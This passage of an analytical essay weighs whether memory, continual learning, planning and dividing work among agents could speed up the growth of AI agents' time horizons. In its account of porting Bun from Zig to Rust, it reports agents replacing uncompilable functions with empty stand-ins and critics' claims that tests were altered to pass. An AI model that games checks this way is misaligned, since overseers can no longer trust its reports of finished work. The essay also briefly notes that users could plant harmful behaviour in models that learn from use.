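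In these tests a model only has to read, but an agent also has to act. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* separates the number of steps from context length by giving models the same operations in three ways. In the first, models received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the second, they still received one instruction per turn but saw only recent history and a record of the current state. In the third, they received all the instructions in a single prompt.

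Success fell fastest with the shortened history. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened one and 33% with the single prompt. Three doublings would lower an agent's success rate from 80% to 52% with the full history, but to 34% with the shortened one. The paper concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

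That conclusion is too broad. The tasks were artificial and had at most 32 operations, so even the full histories were short compared with a million-token context window. Many of the models were also small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. But the experiment shows that removing an agent's record of its own work can do more harm than leaving it in.

### Longer windows

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, divides agents' memory into context, external storage and weights. It finds that all three trade accuracy of recall against how long the memory lasts. The context window is the most accurate because it keeps the exact text, but its contents vanish when the session ends. There is also no simple way to combine what many copies of a model have learned in separate windows.

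Storage may become less of a limit. A standard eight-chip server in early 2025 had at most 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, while a system that Nvidia planned for 2028 would have 147. At 320 kilobytes per token, that would hold about 30 years of the imagined worker's experience, if a company gave the whole machine to one agent. At this rate, memory per system would double roughly every six months, which is slower than the recent four-month doubling of the time horizon. If longer tasks needed proportionally more context, hardware alone would not improve fast enough to sustain the trend or speed it up.

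Using the stored text well is probably the harder problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that accuracy may fall when a company trains a model on short contexts and then deploys it on long ones. Patel reads this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones. It could just as naturally mean that companies can fix the problem by training on longer contexts, at a higher cost.

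### Notes and summaries

Most long-running agents depend on their scaffold for memory. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold has the model summarise its work, then clears the older text so the model can continue from the summary. It can also save files outside the window and search them later, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a variant called Context-Folding, in which an agent opens a separate branch for a subtask, completes it, then replaces the whole branch with a short summary.

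A summary leaves out whatever the agent didn't expect to need. Suppose the agent writes a new 20,000-token summary whenever its context window fills, and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail from the first day. Over six months of work, or 7.2 million tokens, an agent with a one-million-token window would summarise seven times, and the detail would have a 70% chance of surviving. With a 200,000-token window, it would summarise 39 times, and the chance would be under 14%. Longer windows reduce the number of summaries and better summaries lose less each time, so the two improvements compound.

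An agent can avoid this loss by keeping the complete record and looking up only the parts it needs. *UNREAL* gives some evidence that this works. On LOFT, a benchmark that requires finding information in very long inputs, models did better when they read selected passages than when they read everything, for every amount of selected text tested. But these were questions about existing documents, and an agent in the middle of a project may not realise there is something to look up.

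Agents often manage their notes badly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a study in which software agents' performance fell faster and faster as their conversations grew longer. The agents increasingly reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries, which left less room for useful information.

Patel thinks notes have a more basic limit. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once, then writes notes for the next. He argues that no set of notes would let a later student play well on the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to change the player's brain.

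The analogy is convincing for skills that the model lacks entirely. But a coding agent joining a project can already program, so it is more like a professional saxophonist learning a new piece, and written notes would help that player a great deal. How much agents lose by relying on notes probably depends on whether a job mainly requires new facts or new skills.

### Changing the weights during use

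Updating the weights would make learning last without filling the context window. It would also compress experience. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B's weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less than the cache holds per token of context. A model can't recall most of its training text word for word, but it keeps general patterns, which are often more useful for doing a job.

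The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so adjusting them for new material can overwrite old abilities. Developers can reduce this by mixing old training data with the new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA works for small changes but not large ones, according to Transformer, which compares it to adding sticky notes to a cookbook.

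Google researchers have proposed deeper changes. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it meets surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly to protect older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less.

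Another difficulty is that weight updates usually need far more examples than one job provides. Cursor, a coding tool, updates a model from live use, but that model learns only which suggested edits users accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. A new employee can learn how an office works from a few weeks of varied experiences.

Patel's preferred answer is on-policy self-distillation. An agent first works for, say, a week and builds up a context *c* full of useful experience. The same model then attempts a problem *x* without that context. At each token, training compares its predictions with those of the experienced version, which still has *c*, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. One way to write the quantity to be minimised is

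$$L=\sum_i D\big(p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<i})\big)$$

Here *y*<sub><*i*</sub> is the answer written so far, and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. The method needs no test that scores the final result, and it gives the model feedback on every token instead of once per task. Training changes only what affects the predictions, so it should disturb other abilities less than learning the whole transcript would.

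However, self-distillation can pass on only what the model learned from its context. If the model overlooks an important fact in a long context, the updated weights will lack it. This kind of continual learning therefore partly depends on longer windows that work well, although such windows are also an alternative to it.

More speculatively, a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, which Patel calls dreaming. He points to EfficientZero, which would probably beat a human novice at a new Atari game after each had played it for two hours. It plays dozens of simulated games for every real step. But an Atari game is much easier to simulate than a company or a court case. No published result yet shows any of these methods improving performance on tasks lasting days or weeks by as much as ordinary model releases do.

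### How learning could bend the line

The strongest argument that memory and learning on the job could speed up the trend comes from how people handle long projects. Someone on a ten-year project doesn't need ten times as much memory at each step as someone on a one-year project. People also improve as they go, and often succeed at a step they failed at earlier. An agent with fixed weights can learn from what is in its context window, but its underlying skill stays the same.

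A simple model shows what such learning could do. Suppose an agent's hazard rate falls with experience. It halves after *τ* hours, reaches a third of its starting value after 2*τ* hours, and so on. If the agent's horizon without learning is *h₀*, its starting hazard is ln 2 / *h₀*. Adding up the hazard until the chance of success reaches 50% gives

$$h=\tau\left(e^{h_0/\tau}-1\right)$$

The table applies the formula to three horizons, each four months of recent progress apart.

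| Horizon without learning | With learning, *τ* = 40 hours | With learning, *τ* = 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 20 hours (1.2×) | 27 hours (1.7×) |
| 32 hours | 49 hours (1.5×) | 102 hours (3.2×) |
| 64 hours | 158 hours (2.5×) | 858 hours (13×) |

Learning adds little when tasks end before the agent has learned much. As the horizon grows, the same speed of learning becomes more valuable. In the last column, the horizon doubles five times in eight months, whereas it would double twice on the straight trend. Continual learning could therefore produce superexponential growth even if nobody improved the learning method after it was introduced.

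This depends on the hazard falling towards zero. If experience can remove at most three-quarters of it, because the rest comes from random slips or from subtasks beyond the model's ability, learning can make the horizon at most four times as long. That would shift the trend up by at most two doublings, or eight months of progress.

METR's results also don't clearly show a falling hazard in either people or agents. Zhao's tests even found evidence against one in agents, which fits the view that agents with fixed weights learn little as they work. But those tests can't show what would happen if the weights changed.

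### Why the trend might absorb it

People can do long projects with limited memory, which shows that a solution exists but not that it will arrive suddenly. A commenter on METR's original results used the same fact to argue that companies would find any new design they needed through ordinary progress, keeping the trend exponential or making it superexponential.

Other methods may already be providing much of the benefit of continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks companies only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that saved memories, LoRA and periodic retraining can supply part of what Patel wants. If so, continual learning would add only the rest, and a forecaster who added its full value to the trend would count some of it twice.

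In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicted that continual learning would improve gradually, as learning from context has since GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020, rather than through one decisive breakthrough. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, but the millionth might see little that the others had missed. He suggested that improvement might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies. If so, exponential growth in use would keep the trend straight, just as exponential growth in training compute would.

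On the other side, Patel's August essay describes a feedback loop. A better model attracts more users with harder work, and their feedback improves it further. This could speed up progress if use grew much faster than before. But it might mainly widen the leading company's advantage over its rivals, since a user who switches models shifts experience from one company to another without adding to the total.

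Practical and safety problems would also slow the change. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it serves more than 2,400 requests at once. A large company could share one customised set of weights among its staff, but an individual with a personal set might use computing power 100 times less efficiently. Users could also plant harmful behaviour in a model that learns from them, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) also notes that many alignment methods assume the model doesn't change. Companies might therefore collect experience and release tested updates in batches, much as they already release new models.

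METR's time horizon could also miss much of the improvement. Its tasks are self-contained, so months of experience at a particular company wouldn't help an agent complete them. Learning on the job might let an agent do much longer tasks at that company while hardly changing METR's trend line. It would affect the trend line mainly if what the model learned also made it better at unfamiliar tasks.

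### What Patel, Karpathy and others now expect

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. This was a main reason he expected AGI later than many of his guests did. Kokotajlo replied that his median for an intelligence explosion was 2028 and that continual learning seemed to be their only serious disagreement. In December 2025 Patel expected AGI within a decade or two.

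In his 2026 essays, he is more optimistic about how soon continual learning could arrive. In the June essay, he sketches how it might work by the end of 2027. An agent would work alongside a user for a week, and if the user approved of the result, the base model would absorb what the agent had learned. Models would then improve mainly through experience from use. He still thinks continual learning is necessary, and in August he held that AIs couldn't do whole jobs as well as people by passing notes from one session to the next.

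Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was also doubtful in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his view that agents were promising but far from reliable, and that AGI was at least a decade away. He thought agents lacked several things, including continual learning, but that was probably not his main reason for doubt. *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as expecting a major change in how language models learn and saying that "three or four or five" big papers were still needed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz treats the ten-year figure as a judgement based on experience, not a calculation. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Karpathy reversed his view of agents within two months.

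Some researchers expected continual learning to be solved early, but there is little evidence so far that they were right. Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought weight-based learning closer than people commonly assume. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He also has a commercial interest in the claim, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

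Meanwhile, agents have taken on longer work without continual learning. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy wrote in October 2026 that advanced AI can now finish in weeks some tasks that might have taken top professionals years. If he is right, some very long tasks don't require continual learning, at least in highly technical fields. But he also wrote that most professionals see only a modest benefit, as one would expect if their work depends on knowledge that an agent can gain only on the job.

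## Could better planning and division of work speed up the trend?

Even an agent with a perfect memory could fail a long task, because it also has to choose a plan, carry it out, and revise it when something unexpected happens. These are separate abilities. A driver, for example, can choose a bad route, miss a turn on a good one, or keep heading for a closed bridge. If agents fail at long tasks mainly because they plan badly, a model that planned well could do much longer ones. And if a good plan can divide a year of work into pieces that today's agents can handle, the time horizon might increase sharply without any improvement in the agents themselves.

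### Choosing a plan

Until recently, language models failed even simple formal planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested more recent models on 360 new tasks from eight domains of the International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs. Each task describes the starting state, the goal, and exactly what every available action does. In a delivery task, the model might have to list the loading, driving and unloading steps that get each package to its city. A separate program then checks the plan. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name with a random string so models couldn't rely on what a word like "truck" usually means.

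| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best specialised planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. On the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before, out of 141. Some valid plans were very long, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. The strongest models can therefore plan well when they have a complete description of the world. Most of this improvement came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, so METR's trend line already includes it.

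Real requests are rarely so tidy. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 4,209 cases, some with broken tools, irrelevant tools or impossible tasks. When they used the benchmark to guide improvements to agents' plans on 400 tasks from two other tests, three models planned better and carried out the tasks better.

### Carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models a complete plan for a running sum. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) ran a similar test on live websites. They gave gpt-5-nano, a small model from 2025, human-written plans for 104 tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The plans had only about three subgoals each, yet the agent completed every subgoal in 38.5% of tasks. If the subgoals are independent, the agent had about a 73% chance of completing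 each one. A third of its actions had no effect on the page. One round of replanning helped a lot. The revised plans were less like the human ones but worked better, probably because the agent had by then seen how the websites behaved.

Agents also depart from their own plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked the runs and found that the agents carried out all the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of web tasks, the share fell from 39% for plans of four or five steps to 10% for plans of eight to ten. If every step were equally likely to fail, a plan twice as long would be carried out in full 15% of the time (0.39 squared), not far from the observed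 10%.

Agents are sometimes right to depart from a plan that isn't working. But when the researchers used software that made agents follow the type of plan they had chosen, success rose from 48% to 92% on a text-based simulation of household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. If the hazard is constant, these gains would make the horizon almost nine times as long for household tasks but only 1.2 times as long for software. Part of the household gain may come from extra attempts, because the type of plan that worked best there involved trying several approaches and keeping the most promising result.

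METR's 2025 tally of failures also suggests that better planning would bring only a small gain on software tasks. Poor planning or tool choice was the main cause of 6 of o1's 32 failures, and removing all six would have made its horizon about 1.2 times as long. At the recent pace, that equals little more than a month of progress. Planning probably matters more in tasks far longer than the ones o1 attempted.

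### Revising a plan over hundreds of days

Simulated businesses test all these abilities together. They measure coherence over time, which *YC-Bench* (2026) describes as keeping to a goal over hundreds or thousands of steps, remembering crucial facts, and not collapsing into repetitive or invented behaviour.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts each of 16 models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and complaints. Spending on research takes weeks to pay off, and meanwhile competitors improve and customers' preferences change. Every simulated week, the scaffold clears the agent's history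 and keeps only the agent's notes. The score is the cash left at the end.

| Agent | Final cash, best of three runs | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | not reported |

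Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with. The fixed rules kept prices constant and focused on a few groups of customers. These rules are a demanding comparison because the researchers tried many versions in the simulation and kept the best, while each agent had to learn as it went.

Revising the plan seems to have mattered. Fable 5 was still changing its strategy late in its best run. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and then did little, and Opus 4.7, which ended with about $71,000, settled early on cutting costs. The task also became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitor, whose improvements force the agent to adapt. No model made a profit in a 50-day version either, so length alone may not explain the failures. But that result is hard to interpret, because a new company may need more than 50 days to earn back its early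 spending.

Agents also did much worse than people in *MerchantBench* (2026), where they ran an online shop for 365 simulated days. Across 48 runs with eight models, the best configuration reached 27.3% of the human participants' average final net assets. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents traded with one another as coffee farmers, roasters and retailers for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but this ranking doesn't show how the models compare with a competent person.

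### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models can't really plan. In his view, planning means predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the sequence with the best outcome. He thinks this requires a learned model of the world, which a system trained to predict text doesn't acquire. If he is right, planning will improve greatly only when developers adopt a different design, and that change could speed up the trend.

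Corrêa and colleagues' results contradict the broad claim, because a correct plan of several hundred steps is hard to write without keeping track of what each action changes. However, the task description fully explained how the models' small world worked, and LeCun's objection concerns systems that have to learn this for themselves.

The business simulations are a better test because agents have to discover how customers respond. Most models did badly, but Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead with much smaller errors than three weaker models, and spent more of their advertising money on the channels that worked best. So language models can partly learn how an unfamiliar world works, at least when it is presented as text and numbers. LeCun could still be right that another design would learn this far better, especially in the physical world, which none of these tests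 covers.

### Can an AI join weeks into a year?

A working year is about 50 weeks. If an AI that could do a week of real work could do a year's work by stringing together week-long tasks, a suitable scaffold would immediately raise its horizon by between five and six doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the recent pace.

Whether this works depends heavily on how well the scaffold can check each week's work. Suppose an agent succeeds at a week-long task with probability *p*, a checker catches a share *c* of the failures, and the agent redoes every week that the checker rejects. The chance that an accepted week is bad is

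$$q=\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

If each week independently has probability *q* of failing, and one failed week ruins the year, the year succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. The table assumes a 50% chance of success each week.

| Share of failed weeks caught | Chance of a successful year |
|---|---|
| None | about one in a quadrillion |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

An agent that fails half the time can complete a year's work in about 100 week-long attempts if a nearly perfect checker reviews each one. Without a checker, an agent that succeeds in 95% of weeks would complete a full year's work only 8% of the time.

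A week of real work is harder to check than a week-long benchmark task, and probably harder to do. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues that problems with precise, automatically checkable solutions tend to be easier than other problems, because someone who can state exactly what a solution looks like is usually already close to having it.

The pieces also have to fit together. Fifty pieces form 1,225 pairs, and doubling the number of pieces roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If 1% of the pairs clash, the project has about a dozen conflicts that checking each piece separately could miss. The problem is much smaller when each piece affects only a few others.

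Early choices also constrain later ones. A poor database design from week 2 might pass every check until week 40, when the project needs to store something the design can't hold. Redoing week 40 won't help, and returning to week 2 wastes much of the work in between. Other steps, such as making a payment, may be impossible to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) tests this by having a user change a request after the agent has already acted on it. It varies the share of the agent's steps that are reversible, from all of them down to a quarter.

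### When many agents share the work

Ajeya Cotra took the argument further in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, pointing out that longer work is usually easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is awkward to divide because its parts affect one another. But a team can split up a month-long project, and nearly always should split up one that takes years.

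Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the others and assign work, and with good records, no agent would need to understand the whole project.

Cotra doubts this will fully work, because teams benefit from a shared understanding of the whole project that their records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. When Cotra wrote, METR put the longest time horizon at about 12 hours, but agents had already written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take one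 person weeks or months.

Dividing the work also makes the time horizon ambiguous. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. For METR's tasks, which run up to about 20 hours, the two have been very similar, but for longer tasks they could diverge quickly. Suppose that solo time *S* grows as a power *a* of team time *T*. If the horizon in team time doubles every *D* months, the horizon in solo time then doubles faster:

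$$S\propto T^{a}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{doubling time of } S=\frac{D}{a}$$

With *a* = 2 and *D* = 4, the solo-time horizon would double every two months, which would be a change in slope. Superexponential growth, which Cotra expects if her colleague is right, would require *a* to keep rising as tasks get longer. In either case, METR's line would bend upwards even though agents improved no faster than before in team time.

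METR's rule that a long task must be a single connected piece of work doesn't solve the problem. Under that rule, a year-long project that divides cleanly into two-week pieces counts as a two-week task, so METR might find very few real year-long tasks to test.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The port took 11 days in May, and he published the account in July.

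Sumner ran about 50 workflows in which agents repeatedly wrote, reviewed and fixed code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is some 6,000 hours of work, between eight and nine doublings above the 16 hours that METR gives as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. This is not a 6,000-hour time horizon, because a person managed the project and the work was unusually easy to divide.

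Sumner made the main planning decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to copy the old structure instead of improving it. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to turn Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. In each cycle, one copy of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another made the corrections.

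For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows and had Claude change them when something went wrong. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's work in the shared code repository. Later, when functions wouldn't compile, the agents replaced them with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the agents' instructions each time.

The agents wrote the code faster than they got it working. They added almost 800,000 lines on 4 May alone, but the first full draft didn't run. Sumner considered circular dependencies, where parts of the program depend on each other, the hardest errors to fix. Once the agents had untangled these, the compiler reported about 16,000 more errors. The agents then worked through the failing tests and finished on 14 May.

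The old program made the work easy to divide and check. It specified almost everything the new one should do, and agents could translate most of it file by file. The compiler produced a list of errors that the workflows could divide up. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests still missed 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

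According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics complained that some tests had been altered so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't rule out alterations. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), complains about the quality of Bun's code before the port, and a faithful translation would preserve many of its weaknesses. But the new version does seem to work in practice. Simon Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

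### Work without a version to copy

Fable 5 was also the best model in CEO-Bench, where it went bankrupt in one run out of three and never beat the fixed rules. Some of the difference is because it had no human manager there, but the work was also much harder to divide and check. A new company has no older version to copy. Its prices affect how much advertising is worthwhile, so separate agents can't set the two independently. The agent also can't rerun a month to see whether another decision would have worked better. *Business Arena* (2026) similarly points out that, unlike real markets, even long coding benchmarks have a correct answer and an environment that doesn't change while the agent works.

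Dividing work among agents could therefore raise METR's time horizon well before it helps with most long projects, because METR's tasks also have clear success criteria. Code translation will probably benefit early. In its guide to such work, Anthropic reports that individual developers there translated ten code packages in a month. If the gain comes mainly from better scaffolds, it will probably raise the trend line once without making it steeper. For the trend to steepen, agents would have to keep improving, faster than before, at deciding how to divide a project and noticing when the pieces are going wrong, which Sumner did himself.

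## Did earlier new techniques bend the trend?

At least one new technique seems to have bent the trend. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length and to act through tools. This is the best precedent for a similar speedup from better error recovery, memory or planning. How strongly it supports forecasts of such a speedup depends on whether the faster growth lasts and how often changes of this size happen.

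### What changed in 2024

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text. Each prediction can be scored immediately, and a data centre can run billions of them. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay on METR's first results, guesses that training consisted of perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Models were trained on text about long projects but had hardly ever attempted one. In the essay's example, Claude played Pokémon and spent hours wandering through levels a person could finish in minutes, often forgetting where it was or repeating what it had already done.

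Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model through practice. The model attempts a problem, writes out its reasoning, and in agent training also runs commands and reads the results. A program then scores only the outcome, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. Training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, so the model can learn on its own to check an answer or abandon a failing approach.

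Practice takes more computing on longer tasks because feedback is scarcer. A ten-hour video game might give one score at the end, and a billion such games would take ten billion hours. Developers who wanted to begin with little computing therefore had to use short problems.

The new training also made it worthwhile to let a model think for longer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create the reasoning model o1, said that models do better the longer they think on basically any reasoning benchmark (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). Developers could now use computing power in two new ways, to give a model more practice before release and to let it reason more on each task afterwards.

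### A temporary bump or a faster rate?

Hilton argued in 2025 that the faster growth should fade. RL was new and started from a small base, so companies could increase its compute very quickly. Once RL costs about as much as the rest of training, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If RL starts at 1% of the cost of the other training and grows a hundredfold a year, while the rest grows fourfold, it catches up after about 17 months. The time horizon should then grow at roughly its older rate, unless another new technique arrives.

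The AI Futures Project leaned the other way. It pointed out that companies mostly weren't trying to lengthen horizons in 2020, and began to do so deliberately once short horizons had become a major obstacle. It quoted METR's view that agency training would probably raise the growth rate but could also bring a one-time boost. It also suggested a third possibility, that models have begun to learn the general skills people use on projects of any length. In that case the steepening would be the start of an upward curve. At the time, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2030 on the older trend and in 2027 on the newer one.

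Evidence since then favours the faster rate, though only moderately. Hilton recommended extrapolating one year ahead from the last year of data, and five years ahead from the last five. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours in August 2025. Six months later, horizons would have reached about 11 hours at the 109-day doubling time that METR's original suite gives for models since 2024, or about seven hours at the long-run doubling time of 196 days. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Hilton's one-year rule did well, and the slowdown he expected had not begun. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so this comparison alone can't rule out the long-run rate.

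The AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of the doubling time in its update for the first quarter of 2026, partly because it found that new models had continued the fast trend. Epoch's index has also kept most of its speedup. Since April 2024 it has gained roughly 15 points more than it would have at the earlier rate. At Naam's ratio of five points per doubling, that is about three extra doublings of the 80% horizon, or 21 months of progress at the older pace.

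That lead would remain even if growth returned to the older rate now. In that case, the steepening would have been a level shift spread over two and a half years. While such a shift is under way, it looks the same as a change in slope.

Hilton gave no date for the slowdown, and the 17 months in the example could easily be 40 if the starting share were smaller or growth were slower. He also acknowledged that bumps from several techniques might overlap. If longer thinking keeps adding to the horizon after RL spending levels off, the trend could stay steep even if neither technique produces a lasting increase by itself.

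### Past breakthroughs are already in the line

A long straight trend includes the effects of whatever breakthroughs happened along the way. Let steady improvement add *g* doublings a year, and let a breakthrough worth *b* doublings arrive every *T* years. The average growth is then

$$\text{doublings per year} = g+\frac{b}{T}$$

METR's long-run trend is about 1.7 doublings a year. If a breakthrough worth one doubling came every two years, breakthroughs supplied 0.5 doublings a year and steady improvement supplied the other 1.2. Another breakthrough of the same size after the usual two years would keep the trend straight rather than steepen it. If none came, the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to ten.

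A new ability bends the line upwards only if it improves performance more than earlier ones did or arrives sooner than usual. With the same figures, one breakthrough a year would shorten the doubling time to between five and six months. The reasoning models of 2024 seem to have brought a larger gain than usual, since they added three doublings beyond a trend that already included earlier advances. GPT-3's ability in 2020 to learn from examples in its prompt left no obvious bend in METR's line, but METR tested only a handful of models from those years, so it could have missed a small bend.

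One bend in about seven years is too little data to estimate well how often bends happen. If they occur at random at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 15 months to one every few centuries. Other technologies provide a larger sample.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve of the trends had at least one jump of 100 years or more that clearly departed from the earlier path. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, which would give a trend as long as METR's less than a 1% chance of containing one. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to have jumps, so they treat their frequencies as a loose upper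 bound.

This base rate is lower than the relevant one for time horizons, because AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress, which is far too high a threshold for such a fast trend. At METR's long-run rate, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, which would multiply the horizon more than a hundred thousand times. An eightfold jump would be dramatic for AI, but it equals less than two years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in image recognition from AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom, or in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, but either field could have had jumps of a year or two.

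The kind of measure also seemed to matter. Of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as ship size, 11 had at least one jump equal to a century or more of progress. None of the six trends in a product's overall performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day, had a jump that large, though six trends are too few to establish a rule. METR's time horizon is more like a measure of overall performance, because it combines many skills.

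Changes in the rate of progress are more like what happened in 2024. AI Impacts describes several that came at about the same time as a new technique or design.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book production | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | printing press |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | a new ceramic material |
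| Flight airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | jet-propelled cars |

Book production is the closest parallel because its doubling time is known both before and after printing. Printing made it grow 2.4 times as fast, while AI horizons grew 1.75 times as fast when their doubling time fell from seven months to four. These cases come from four of about 21 areas, so new techniques sometimes change the slope of a trend. But the records cover decades or centuries, so on this evidence alone a second change within the next two or three years is unlikely. The chance is probably higher because AI research moves much faster than bridge building did, but the historical records don't show how much higher.

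### Did mathematics speed up in 2026?

Mathematics may be a second case. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on grade-school problems, slightly below the 60% scored by a group of children aged nine to twelve. Brown says the time a human mathematician needs for the problems that models can solve has since grown tenfold each year. A commenter who held accuracy at about 83% gave different dates for the later increases.

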